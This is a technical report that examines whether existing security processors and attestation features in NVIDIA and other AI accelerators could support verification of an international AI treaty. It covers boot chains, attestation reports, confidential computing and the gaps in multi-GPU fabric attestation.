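# Existing On-Die Roots of Trust in Data-Center AI Accelerators as a Basis for Treaty Attestation

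## What is an on-die root of trust, and what would a treaty ask it to prove?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) or Huawei's Ascend neural processing unit (NPU). Many data-center accelerators contain one or more security processors, which are small processors that check the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs on its control processors), guard its cryptographic keys or sign reports about its state. These functions all depend on a core of hardware and unchangeable code that engineers call the root of trust. An on-die root of trust sits on the same piece of silicon as the circuits it protects.

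Chip makers include these blocks for ordinary cybersecurity reasons: to keep malicious firmware off the chip and to let customers check the state of machines they rent in someone else's building. Some AI governance researchers think the blocks could also help verify a treaty. If rival states agreed to limit or supervise AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and a chip that can sign a report about itself could provide some. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that such evidence would reduce the pressure on each side to race because it suspects the other of breaking the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the security features inside AI chips as one of six possible layers of verification. Versions of these features ship in products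 today, but their use to check an AI treaty is still a research design.

### Hashes, signatures and the device identity key

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 48 bytes for the common function SHA-384. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same firmware by comparing 48 bytes, even if the firmware is many megabytes long. A hash of firmware or of a configuration setting, taken for such a comparison, is called a measurement.

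Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular company or device. Certificates form chains. A chip maker's root key signs an intermediate certificate, and the key in that certificate is used to sign the certificate for a single chip's key.

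That last key is the device identity key, unique to one chip and certified by the chip's maker. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes two ways to put it there. (The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, published the document in 2023.) The factory can generate the key elsewhere and copy it onto the chip, but then anyone who handles it along the way could keep a copy. Or the chip can generate the key itself and never release the private half. The second way is safer, but the factory must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from the chip.

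### Secure boot and measured boot

An accelerator starts in stages. The first code, usually stored in read-only memory, loads a small piece of firmware, which loads a larger one, and so on until the chip is ready for work. Under secure boot, each stage runs the next only if the next has a valid signature from the signing authority, which is whoever holds the keys for signing firmware the chip will accept. Baker and colleagues note that in typical products this is the hardware vendor.

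In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and stores the hash where the next stage cannot alter it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes a bootloader, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel. A corrupted bootloader could misreport the kernel, but the read-only code would already have recorded the bootloader's corruption.

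Many designs use both secure boot and measured boot because they have different weaknesses. Secure boot alone allows any version that the signing authority has signed and not revoked, including one with a serious flaw or a hidden function, and an outsider cannot see which version ran. Measured boot alone does not block any version from running, but an outsider with access to the record can tell the versions apart.

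The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes DICE, a scheme that builds the record into the keys themselves. At each reset, a small engine combines a secret unique to the device (UDS) with the hash of the first code it is about to run (FMC):

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

Here H is the hash function and HMAC is a one-way function that mixes a secret with a message. The engine then blocks further access to the secret and passes only the result, called the compound device identifier (CDI), to the new code, which can derive keys from it. If an attacker replaces that code with malware, the malware receives a different CDI and cannot sign with the old keys. Later layers repeat the process. A Linux Plumbers Conference presentation describes each boot layer measuring and certifying the next, then erasing its own private keys.

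### Remote attestation

Remote attestation sends the boot record to someone outside the machine. The IETF document divides the work into roles. The attester is the device that produces the evidence, here the accelerator. The verifier is the software or service that checks the evidence, and it needs an endorsement and a set of reference values, neither of which the chip can supply about itself. The endorsement comes from an endorser, who vouches that the device measures and signs reliably, often by certifying its key. The reference values are the measurements that approved firmware should produce. The manufacturer typically supplies both. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. It might be a bank whose systems refuse to deal with a machine in a bad state. One organization can fill several roles at once.

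A generic exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the accelerator with a request for measurements.
2. The accelerator's security processor gathers the measurements, adds the nonce and signs the whole with a key held in the chip. The result is an attestation report.
3. The accelerator returns the report, along with the certificate chain for its key.
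4. The verifier follows the chain back to a root certificate it already trusts, checks the signature, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier compares each measurement with the reference values and passes its result to the relying party.

The nonce prevents the operator from recording a good report in March and replaying it in June. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows only that the signature came after the request. The measurements in the report may date from the last boot, weeks earlier, and the state of the device may change a moment after it signs. A verifier can narrow the gap by asking more often but cannot eliminate it.

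Devices commonly exchange these messages using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), published by the industry standards association DMTF, defines how one component requests certificates and measurements from another, and leaves the requester to decide what counts as acceptable. It also leaves much to the manufacturer, including whether to support the reply that carries measurements, so a device can conform to SPDM and return none. NVIDIA (2025) documents that its network devices answer SPDM requests for certificates and measurements, using SHA-384 as the hash. In the company's GPUs, a separate set of processors does the corresponding work.

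### What a treaty would need to establish

From a successful exchange, the relying party learns which firmware a genuine chip loaded and how the chip was configured. A treaty on AI would instead be about which models a state trains and deploys, on what data, and with how much computation.

Baker and colleagues work out what an inspecting state would have to establish about an inspected state. (They call the two the Verifier and the Prover. Their Verifier is a party that checks compliance, whereas the verifier in the IETF's scheme is a piece of software or a service.) They limit the problem to large-scale activity, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. They also assume that organizations make confidential declarations, both of the large clusters they own and of how they use them, including model weights, data and training code. The task then splits into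 four subgoals:

- Declared uses are described truthfully. If a company declares that it trained a certain model with certain code and data, it did so.
- Declared uses have the required properties. A truthful declaration can still reveal a breach, such as training data with prohibited biological sequences, or a deployment without the approval that the rules demand.
- Known data centers have no undeclared uses. Declared work accounts for substantially all of the computation that their chips performed.
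- There are no hidden chips, whether in a secret facility, in an undisclosed part of a known one, or scattered in small groups that add up to a large cluster.

If all four subgoals are met, no large-scale violation has taken place. A state that means to cheat will choose the subgoal where inspectors are least likely to notice, so the scheme is only as strong as its weakest part. If a regime would detect 95 percent of false declarations but only 10 percent of hidden clusters, its chance of catching a cheating state that knows these odds is closer to 10 percent.

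Today's attestation reports cover little of this list. The same approved firmware will run both declared and undeclared training jobs, so a match with the reference values does not show that the first or third subgoal has been met. To meet them, the firmware would have to keep a signed record of the work it runs, which researchers call a workload certificate, and the inspecting state would need assurance that nobody could delete a certificate or avoid making one.

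For the second subgoal, Baker and colleagues look to confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect code and data in use from the machine's operator. Both states would examine a test program in advance. The inspected state would then supply its encrypted model, and the inspecting state its encrypted test questions. The hardware would release only a small result, perhaps a pass or a fail, signed to show that the agreed program produced it. Attestation is essential because neither side should hand over its secrets before it knows what program will receive them.

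The fourth subgoal is the hardest for any on-chip mechanism because a chip in a secret facility never receives the nonce. Device identity keys could help inspectors keep a register of known chips and notice when one stops responding, but they cannot reveal a chip that never entered the register. Baker and colleagues consider chips that run only while in compliance, which would make a hidden cluster useless for violations. Such chips would have to resist tampering by their owner, and whoever controlled this restriction could abuse it.

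### Whom the system trusts

Commercial attestation protects a customer from a cloud operator. A hospital that trains a model on rented accelerators has reason to worry about the operator's staff, who control the building, the servers and the host software. It has much less reason to worry about the chip maker, and commercial attestation depends on customers trusting the chip maker. In the scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, someone configures the verifier to trust the manufacturer, normally by storing the manufacturer's key. They also warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust devices on its own premises and distrust the same kind of device elsewhere.

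Neither assumption holds under a treaty. The chips are on the inspected state's territory, in buildings it controls. The owner, the operator, the chip maker and the government may all act together.

| Role | Customer renting an accelerator | Inspecting state checking a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Accelerator in the cloud operator's building | Accelerator on the inspected state's territory |
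| Endorser and source of reference values | Chip maker, which the customer trusts | Chip maker, which may answer to the inspected state |
| Relying party | Customer deciding whether to release data | Inspecting state judging compliance |
| Likely adversary | Cloud operator or an intruder | Owner, operator, maker and government together |

A chip maker working with its government could defeat the attestation without breaking any cryptography. It could certify a key and keep a copy of the private half, which would let a computer anywhere sign reports in the name of a chip that was running something else. It could also sign firmware with a hidden function and publish that firmware's hash as a reference value. In either case, all five steps of the exchange would succeed. DICE does not prevent this. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that the manufacturer or owner may know the device secret,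 depending on how the factory installs it. Some versions of the DICE engine also accept updates from their manufacturer, and those updates do not change the CDI. A hospital can reasonably trust the manufacturer on these points, but they are most of what an inspecting state would need to verify.

If the chips came from a company in the inspecting state, as they would if American inspectors checked American accelerators in a Chinese data center, the inspecting state could put more faith in the maker's endorsements. But the inspected state would depend on a rival's company for the firmware in its most valuable machines. Even an accurate report might harm the inspected state, because, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, an attacker who knows a device runs weak firmware can target it more effectively.

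For treaty use, Baker and colleagues require at least tamper-evident secure boot, so that an inspected state cannot secretly disable or undermine it, and an on-chip signing key that the state can neither read nor overwrite without leaving traces. Unless the chip can also prevent tampering, inspectors would have to examine random samples of chips for signs of it. If the inspecting state does not trust the vendor, it may be possible to revoke the vendor's keys and have someone else approve firmware. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that designers plan for attackers with the resources of a state. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand such attackers.

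## Which security processors sit inside an NVIDIA data-center GPU?

Several small processors in an NVIDIA data-center GPU share the jobs of a root of trust, and NVIDIA has moved jobs from one processor to another between generations. The recent generations are Ampere (A100), Hopper (H100 and H200), Blackwell (B200) and Rubin.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a company white paper, describes how NVIDIA added protections in stages. The V100 checked its boot firmware for corruption. The T4 encrypted the firmware to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws. Ampere servers gained a separate chip that checks whether the firmware is still valid. With Hopper, NVIDIA added measured boot and an on-die root of trust.

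Hopper also introduced confidential computing to NVIDIA's GPUs. In this mode, the GPU runs work for a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU shields from the rest of the host. Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot read. The GPU turns off its performance counters because an eavesdropper could use them to infer what a program is doing. Several of the processors below have some functions that they perform only in this mode.

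NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design but few details. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University have worked out much of the rest. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen et al., 2025) reconstructs the H100's design from patents, talks and experiments, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) revises and extends that account.

### What each block does

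The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the root of trust on the die. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts from read-only memory inside the GPU at power-on, without waiting for the host's CPU. It also answers queries about settings such as confidential-computing mode. Each setting has a current value and a stored value that takes effect at the next boot.

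The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the whole GPU, including initializing it and allocating its resources. The kernel driver, the privileged software through which the host's operating system controls the GPU, used to do this work. The driver is the only host software that communicates with the GSP. When confidential computing is on, the two open an SPDM session and agree on a secret. Gu and colleagues list the keys that an H100 and its driver derive from this secret: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines.

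SEC2, or the Secure Processor, receives commands and data from the confidential virtual machine, checks that nobody on the host has altered them, and decrypts them where necessary. It also wipes protected memory that programs no longer need. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it sends status signals back to the driver unprotected. Gu and colleagues found no explanation for this and want NVIDIA to clarify.

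The copy engines move data into and out of GPU memory. Their hardware encrypts data leaving the protected region, and decrypts data entering it and checks its integrity. Together with the GPU's memory management unit, the copy engines also stop the compute engines from accessing memory outside the protected region once the compute engines have started using the region. Otherwise a program could write its secrets where the host could read them.

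Some boards carry another security chip, called the external root of trust, next to the GPU. On the H100, this chip is Microchip's CEC1736, which protects the flash memory that holds the board's firmware.

These are only the blocks with a known security role. *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees for AI (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites a report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. The FSP, GSP and SEC2 are all RISC-V processors on the H100 die.

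### The boot chain

In a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about whether SEC2 and the on-die root of trust are the same component, an NVIDIA engineer said the H100's boot order is the external chip, FSP, GSP, then SEC2. Most of the details come from the driver's code and documentation.

1. The external chip, if the board has one, starts first. It reads the FSP's firmware from the board's flash memory and authenticates it.
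2. The FSP starts from its own read-only memory and authenticates the same firmware a second time.
3. The driver waits for the FSP to finish, then sends it a message about the first piece of GSP firmware, called the First Mutable Code (FMC). The driver's source code includes the FMC as a ready-made binary. The message gives the FMC's address in the host's memory, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The FSP copies the FMC, checks the signature and starts it.
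4. The FMC loads the main GSP firmware, the resource manager, which the driver's installer has placed as a file in a system directory on the host. The FMC checks this file and starts it.
5. The GSP checks and starts SEC2. This handover takes place inside the GPU, and Gu and colleagues could not observe it. Nor could they find out where SEC2's firmware comes from or how NVIDIA updates it.

When a public key arrives in the same message as a signature, an attacker could substitute their own key and a matching signature. The FSP must therefore have some way to recognize NVIDIA's key, such as a hash of it stored in the chip. The Linux kernel documentation does not describe this check, although the security of every later step depends on it.

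Most of the firmware that manages the GPU is therefore stored on the operator's disk, not on the board. The operator cannot alter it without breaking the signature, but supplies it at each start, and a driver update can replace it. An inspecting state that removed a board and copied its flash memory would not learn which resource manager had been running; for that, it would need the measurements taken at boot.

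The external chip complicates the idea of an on-die root of trust, because the engineer in the forum thread considers it more fundamental than the FSP. It starts first and controls updates to the flash memory. It can also attest to itself and to the flash contents through a management channel that bypasses the host's operating system. On boards that have it, inspectors would need to examine a second chip from a different manufacturer. But the FSP repeats the check, so an attacker who replaced the external chip would still have to get past the FSP to run unsigned firmware.

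Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs boot the GSP through SEC2, while Hopper and Blackwell use the FSP, according to a 2026 patch by Hubbard, an NVIDIA engineer, to the open-source Linux driver Nova. On Ampere, SEC2 boots from read-only memory and runs a loader that starts the GSP.

### Why the GSP's wide access matters

The GSP is a general management processor that also takes part in security. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of it as having "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers.

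The experiments on the H100 fit that description. With confidential computing on, the driver cannot read the protected region directly, so it sends a request to the GSP, which encrypts the data and copies it into a buffer both can access. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one confidential virtual machine. The GSP can therefore read and change memory that the host cannot access directly. The driver's interface to the GSP is also broad, with 1,588 command types defined in NVIDIA's development kit.

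A dedicated security module usually runs a small program with a narrow interface, which makes it easier to examine. The GSP's firmware has to manage a large and complicated chip, and a flaw anywhere in that firmware might expose the protected region. Petrie and Aarne make a similar case for a separate processor to check compliance. It could be smaller and simpler than the rest of the accelerator, and its maker could publish the design without revealing trade secrets.

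NVIDIA divides the GSP's firmware into partitions. According to the engineer in the forum thread, one handles SPDM messages and another signs them. If the separation holds, a flaw in the code that reads messages from outside would not automatically expose the signing key. But the separation depends on hardware and firmware that outsiders cannot inspect.

Firmware on the GSP is well placed to observe what a GPU is doing, so researchers have considered reusing it to check treaty compliance. It would be equally well placed to copy model weights if NVIDIA signed a version with a hidden function.

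### What the H100 experiments established

Gu and colleagues assigned one of a server's eight H100s to a confidential virtual machine. They could not read the chip's firmware, so they studied the traffic around it. They added recording code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and followed calls to each engine. The driver that applications use to run CUDA programs is closed-source, so they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library it calls, with their own version and logged the cryptographic operations. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

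They also tested the firewall that protects the GPU's control registers, the storage locations through which software configures a device and reads its status. Without confidential computing, a host administrator can read and change these registers. On the H100, the host reaches them through a 16 MB range of addresses. A scanning program read the whole range 4 bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads for each mode.

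| Result of the read | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall cut the number of fields that returned values from about 333,000 to 1,042. Most of what these fields reveal is unknown because NVIDIA does not publish the register specifications. The researchers identified one exposed value, a pointer to newly recorded memory faults, and judged the risk low. They asked NVIDIA what the others are and why the host needs them. A zero does not show that a register is hidden, since an empty address could also return zero. The scan only read registers, so it does not show which ones a host could change.

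Even a perfect result would meet only part of a treaty's verification requirements, because the scan tests only whether an operator can look into the GPU from outside. The firmware that produces measurements runs behind the firewall, which would protect that firmware even if the measurements were false.

The channel between the driver and the GSP had a clearer weakness. Both encrypt the contents of their messages but leave the headers and queue positions readable in shared memory. A host attacker could use these to follow the GSP's activity and sometimes infer the type of command. In their later paper, Gu and colleagues add that an attacker could reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the queue positions. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

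### Which processor produces the attestation report?

Published accounts conflict over which processor handles the attestation report. In its patents, NVIDIA assigns the report to SEC2 and gives only SEC2 access to the device identity key, which the factory burns into fuses on the die. But *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a 2023 NVIDIA and Microsoft presentation by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, shows the FSP next to the identity-key fuses in its Hopper diagrams and shows SEC2 there only in its Ampere diagram. Gu and colleagues read the presentation as assigning the report to the FSP.

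The forum thread points to the GSP, whose attestation partition signs the SPDM messages. Gu and colleagues also link the device identity certificate to the GSP's read-only boot code. These accounts may describe different steps of one process, with one processor protecting the identity key and another signing with a key derived from it. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved functions between the FSP and SEC2 as the architecture evolved. Public evidence is not enough to settle the question.

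Gu and colleagues think the choice between the FSP and SEC2 does not affect security, because the user already trusts both. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but an inspecting state would need to know which processor can reach the keys. For example, if the GSP signs the report, the signing key is on the same processor as the resource manager.

### What changed in Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell keeps the FSP-led boot chain. Hubbard (2026) notes in a later patch to Nova that Hopper uses version 1 of the FSP's boot handshake and Blackwell uses version 2. Blackwell and later GPUs may also have a second route, since Gu and colleagues infer from the driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP by a process much like the FSP's. The Linux kernel documentation describes only the FSP's route for Blackwell and states that SEC2 plays no part in it.

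NVIDIA's own account of Blackwell focuses on connections between chips. In one Hopper mode, eight GPUs serve a single confidential virtual machine, but data crosses NVLink, the company's link between GPUs, unencrypted. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Blackwell encrypts NVLink and supports up to eight GPUs per confidential virtual machine. With a compatible CPU, a Blackwell GPU can also exchange data directly with the virtual machine's memory over an encrypted connection, without the shared buffers that Hopper needs.

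The software that NVIDIA released in August 2025 did less, supporting confidential computing on the B200 with only one GPU per virtual machine, a limit that NVIDIA calls temporary (NVIDIA, 2025). It also lacked key rotation for Blackwell, the regular replacement of the keys that protect data in transit. Large training runs use many GPUs together, so protecting one GPU at a time covers little of the activity that a treaty would address.

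NVIDIA says its third-generation confidential computing extends protection to the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It lists the platform's chips as in full production. The abstract of an NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026) mentions the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches as one system. It also describes work to extend attestation to "out-of-band" channels, which do not run through the host's operating system. These announcements do not establish whether Rubin GPUs divide the work among the FSP, GSP and SEC2 as Hopper does.

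### What outsiders can inspect

NVIDIA has open-sourced its kernel drivers and nvTrust, a set of tools for configuring confidential computing and checking attestation reports. The Nova driver is also open source. This code shows what the host sends to the FSP and how NVIDIA's software checks a report. The GPU's firmware, the CUDA driver and most of the register specifications remain closed. The open kernel driver's source code includes some of this closed firmware, the FMC, as a binary file.

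Formal verification could provide stronger assurance by proving mathematically that code or a circuit meets a written specification. Nertney calls immutability and formal verification the foundation of a root of trust, and Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on NVIDIA's RISC-V processors "appears to be formally verified". Neither passage identifies the code that NVIDIA verified or the properties it proved. To rely on such a proof, an inspecting state would need the specification, the proof, the code, and evidence that the chips in the data center run that code.

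## What does an NVIDIA attestation report prove?

The firmware on an NVIDIA GPU is closed, but an attestation report lets an outsider check which version the GPU has loaded. If a report passes every check, a genuine NVIDIA GPU signed it after the verifier requested it, and the GPU's firmware and settings are ones NVIDIA approves. Almost every part of that conclusion depends on something NVIDIA has certified or published.

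### Checking one H100

A customer normally runs the check from a confidential virtual machine on the same server as the GPU, before loading any secrets. Gu and colleagues describe the steps for an H100, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same steps for a Blackwell GPU.

The verifier starts by collecting five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key, which signs reports, and for the device identity key in its fuses. The kernel driver supplies NVIDIA's provisioner, model and root certificates. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It then checks the signatures up to that root. If they are all valid, NVIDIA has certified the device identity key, and the device identity key has certified the attestation key. The verifier still has to trust NVIDIA that the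 identity key is inside a GPU and that nobody kept a copy.

The GPU derives the attestation key during boot from measurements that include some of its security fuses. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier compares the firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report. This makes it harder to pair a report with a certificate for different firmware.

The verifier next asks NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service whether the company has revoked each certificate. Each query carries its own nonce, so nobody can replay an old answer. This check matters more than it would for a website because the certificates on the chip effectively never expire. Intel (2026) published a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs in which the expiry date is December 31, 9999. A "good" response shows that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate, but the service would also return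 "good" if someone had extracted the chip's key without NVIDIA noticing.

The verifier then requests the report. It contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash, a size and a field that specifies the type of measurement. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is the firmware in the board's flash memory. The verifier checks the signature against the attestation certificate and confirms that the report contains the nonce it sent. These checks show that the 64 hashes came from the holder of the attestation key, but not whether they match known-good values. The verifier also relies on the GPU's hardware and early firmware to have measured everything else accurately.

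The word "driver" in the version block is misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that the check still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module. A reply explains that the measurement covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the kernel driver itself, which runs on the CPU. To detect a modified kernel driver, the verifier needs separate evidence from the CPU about the software in the virtual machine. An inspecting state that relied on the kernel driver to count or log jobs therefore could not tell from the GPU's report whether someone had altered that driver.

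To interpret the hashes, the verifier downloads a file of reference values for each of the two version numbers from NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. Each file has its own certificate chain, which the verifier completes with a stored root certificate before checking the file's signature. The files show which measurements NVIDIA considers correct for those versions, but not what the firmware does or whether NVIDIA computed the values from the firmware it says it did. The user in the forum thread also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply did not address the question. An outside evaluation by the security firm CENSUS found that the attestation process worked as expected, but criticized firmware trust anchors that nobody can verify independently and a signing scheme that concentrates trust in vendors.

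The verifier checks each measurement against the values that the two files allow, and a mismatch means that the GPU is not in an approved state. In Intel's sample, the relying party then receives the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the two version numbers, confirmation of secure boot, the debugging status (disabled in this case) and the outcome of each check, but no information about what the GPU computed.

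The last step is to set a "ready" bit. When confidential computing is on, the driver blocks all work until someone does this. NVIDIA notes in the documentation for its attestation software that a successful check does not set the bit automatically, so the user or the system that manages the server must set it. The bit therefore records a decision by whoever controls the virtual machine, and is not itself evidence that anyone checked the GPU. For example, a GPU in devtools mode, a debugging configuration, starts with the bit already set but fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes.

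An inspecting state should therefore ask for the signed report rather than the state of the bit. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, which suits a customer deciding whether to release a decryption key. But a treaty might cover a training run that lasts months, and a single report from startup would be weak evidence about the rest of the run.

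### Who can run the check, and can it run offline?

The customer can run the verifier locally, send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), or use another company's service. NRAS performs the comparison on NVIDIA's computers and returns a signed result. This is convenient, but the relying party must also trust NVIDIA's verifier.

Intel's Trust Authority, a third-party attestation service, still relies on NVIDIA for GPU attestation. It checks the evidence from an Intel CPU itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, NRAS. It then checks the signature on NVIDIA's result and includes that result in its own signed document. The document therefore carries signatures from two competing companies, but for the GPU both signatures are based on NVIDIA's assessment. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no result. Intel also offers a local verifier for GPU evidence,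 which replaces the call to NRAS but still needs NVIDIA's reference files and revocation responses.

A local verifier also depends on online services. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows the comparison taking place on the customer's machine while the RIM and OCSP services remain in NVIDIA's cloud. An inspected state would still not have to connect a sensitive facility to an American company's servers, because the GPU only has to receive a nonce and return a signed report. Inspectors could carry nonces into a data center with no internet connection, carry the reports out, and complete the check on their own computer.

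Inspectors could do most of the verification without contacting NVIDIA. They could store the root certificates and reference files in advance and build their own verifier from NVIDIA's open-source attestation software. But they would need new reference files after each firmware update, and they could not get the current revocation status without asking NVIDIA, so they would have to rely on an old answer or skip the revocation check.

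### What can a GPU attest with confidential computing off?

Large training clusters may well run without confidential computing, which slows some work and restricts how GPUs communicate. NVIDIA originally offered attestation only as part of confidential computing, but its current software also supports what it calls general GPU attestation, which does not require a confidential virtual machine.

The main product that uses it is Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-center GPUs. As NVIDIA describes it, a small open-source program on each server obtains signed measurements from the GPUs, daily or on demand, and sends them to NRAS. A dashboard shows the owner which GPUs passed. The service can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA's setup guide for the program, *DEB Installation*, specifies that this attestation is for systems with confidential computing off, and that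 the service can monitor Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, but not attest them.

The obstacle on older chips may be firmware rather than hardware. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, mark-cooper asked whether a GPU could sign a message with its attestation key outside confidential mode, and was told that the hardware can in principle. But an earlier reply noted that NVIDIA must write all the firmware that runs on its GPUs, so neither an owner nor an inspecting state could add the function.

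A report from a GPU in ordinary mode still shows that a genuine chip responded and that its firmware matched NVIDIA's values, but it does not securely link that chip to a particular job. The host's administrator can read and change the GPU's memory, and could also use one GPU to respond to the verifier while running the job on another. According to a reply to mark-cooper, confidential computing is meant to prevent someone from swapping GPUs or rerouting their data during a job.

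Such reports are therefore better suited to keeping an inventory than to checking a claim about a training run. Suppose two states had registered 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. A daily report from each GPU would show that the registered chips were still reachable and had approved firmware. It would not show which building they were in, whether they were busy or what they were computing. The operator could not forge a missing chip's signature, but could refuse to pass on the request and blame a hardware failure.

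### From one GPU to eight

NVIDIA's confidential computing is no longer limited to one GPU, although some writing on AI governance still describes it that way. Gu and colleagues reported the limit in 2025 for the software they tested, and NVIDIA's August 2025 release kept it for Blackwell, but later software removed it. Hopper already had a partial alternative in 2025.

| Mode | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | Links between the GPUs |
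|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Not available |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 NVSwitches | Unencrypted, reserved for one customer |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | 2, 4 or 8 | Encrypted, through switches that customers may share |

NVSwitch chips route NVLink traffic between GPUs. Protected PCIe does not encrypt that traffic, so it keeps other customers off the links by assigning all eight GPUs and all four switches to one virtual machine. NVIDIA announced Protected PCIe as generally available for H100 and H200 systems, with attestation that measures the switches as well as the GPUs. Someone with physical access to the board might still read or alter the traffic, and under a treaty the inspected state has that access.

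Some of these systems are already available in China. Alibaba Cloud documents confidential instances with one or eight NVIDIA GPUs, and its sample command starts a single-GPU instance in Beijing. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also list confidential-computing firmware for the H20 and H800, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market.

NVIDIA now lists support for confidential computing across up to eight GPUs on its Blackwell B200 and B300 server boards. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran both training and serving on eight B200s in confidential mode for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

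The verifier still receives one report per GPU. Intel's service accepts up to eight reports in a single request and adds an overall pass or fail, which only summarizes the separate results. Eight valid reports establish that eight genuine GPUs have approved firmware, but not that those GPUs are connected to one another and to nothing else.

### The gap in the fabric

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) investigated that question on a server with eight B300s. The host's operator uses a program called Fabric Manager to divide the server's NVLink network, or fabric, into partitions. The program offered 15 partitions: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. A customer cannot ask for three GPUs, or for an arbitrary pair.

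The partitions worked, as far as Yin and Wang could test them. Inside a two-GPU confidential virtual machine, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s. When two customers used separate pairs of GPUs at the same time, each could see only its own pair. Four-GPU partitions started and reported healthy links, but a software problem prevented the planned computing tests. A Fabric Manager fault prevented the same tests on all eight GPUs.

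Attestation did not cover the whole partition. From inside the virtual machine, a customer could verify the CPU's evidence, the GPUs' reports and their confidential mode, and could see the apparent layout and health of the links. The customer could not verify which version of Fabric Manager had set up the partition, how the operator had configured it, or what was in the switches' routing tables, which determine where NVLink traffic can go. The customer had to trust the host for all of this, although confidential computing is supposed to make that unnecessary.

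NVLink encryption limits the damage for a commercial customer, since misdirected traffic should be unreadable. The gap is more serious for an inspecting state. Suppose a treaty allowed small clusters for ordinary use but required approval for larger ones. Inspectors would want to know how many GPUs could exchange data at full speed, and the routing state is the best evidence of that. With the present design, they would receive a valid report from each GPU, but their only description of the connections would be unattested and would come from the operator they were checking.

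Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can attest to its own software, and signing the routing state. Either change would help, but only within one server. A large training run also depends on the network between servers, which their study left out.

### Rack-scale attestation on Rubin

A check that covers only eight GPUs would miss 64 of the 72 in a Vera Rubin rack. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack, but how an outsider would attest the rack as a single system is less settled.

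NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip, which connects the GPUs in these racks, among the devices that can answer attestation requests over SPDM. NVIDIA shares reference values for these devices, so an inspector should be able to check the firmware on the switches. However, an operator can change the routing tables without changing the firmware. Firmware measurements would not reveal such a change, so NVIDIA would have to measure the tables too.

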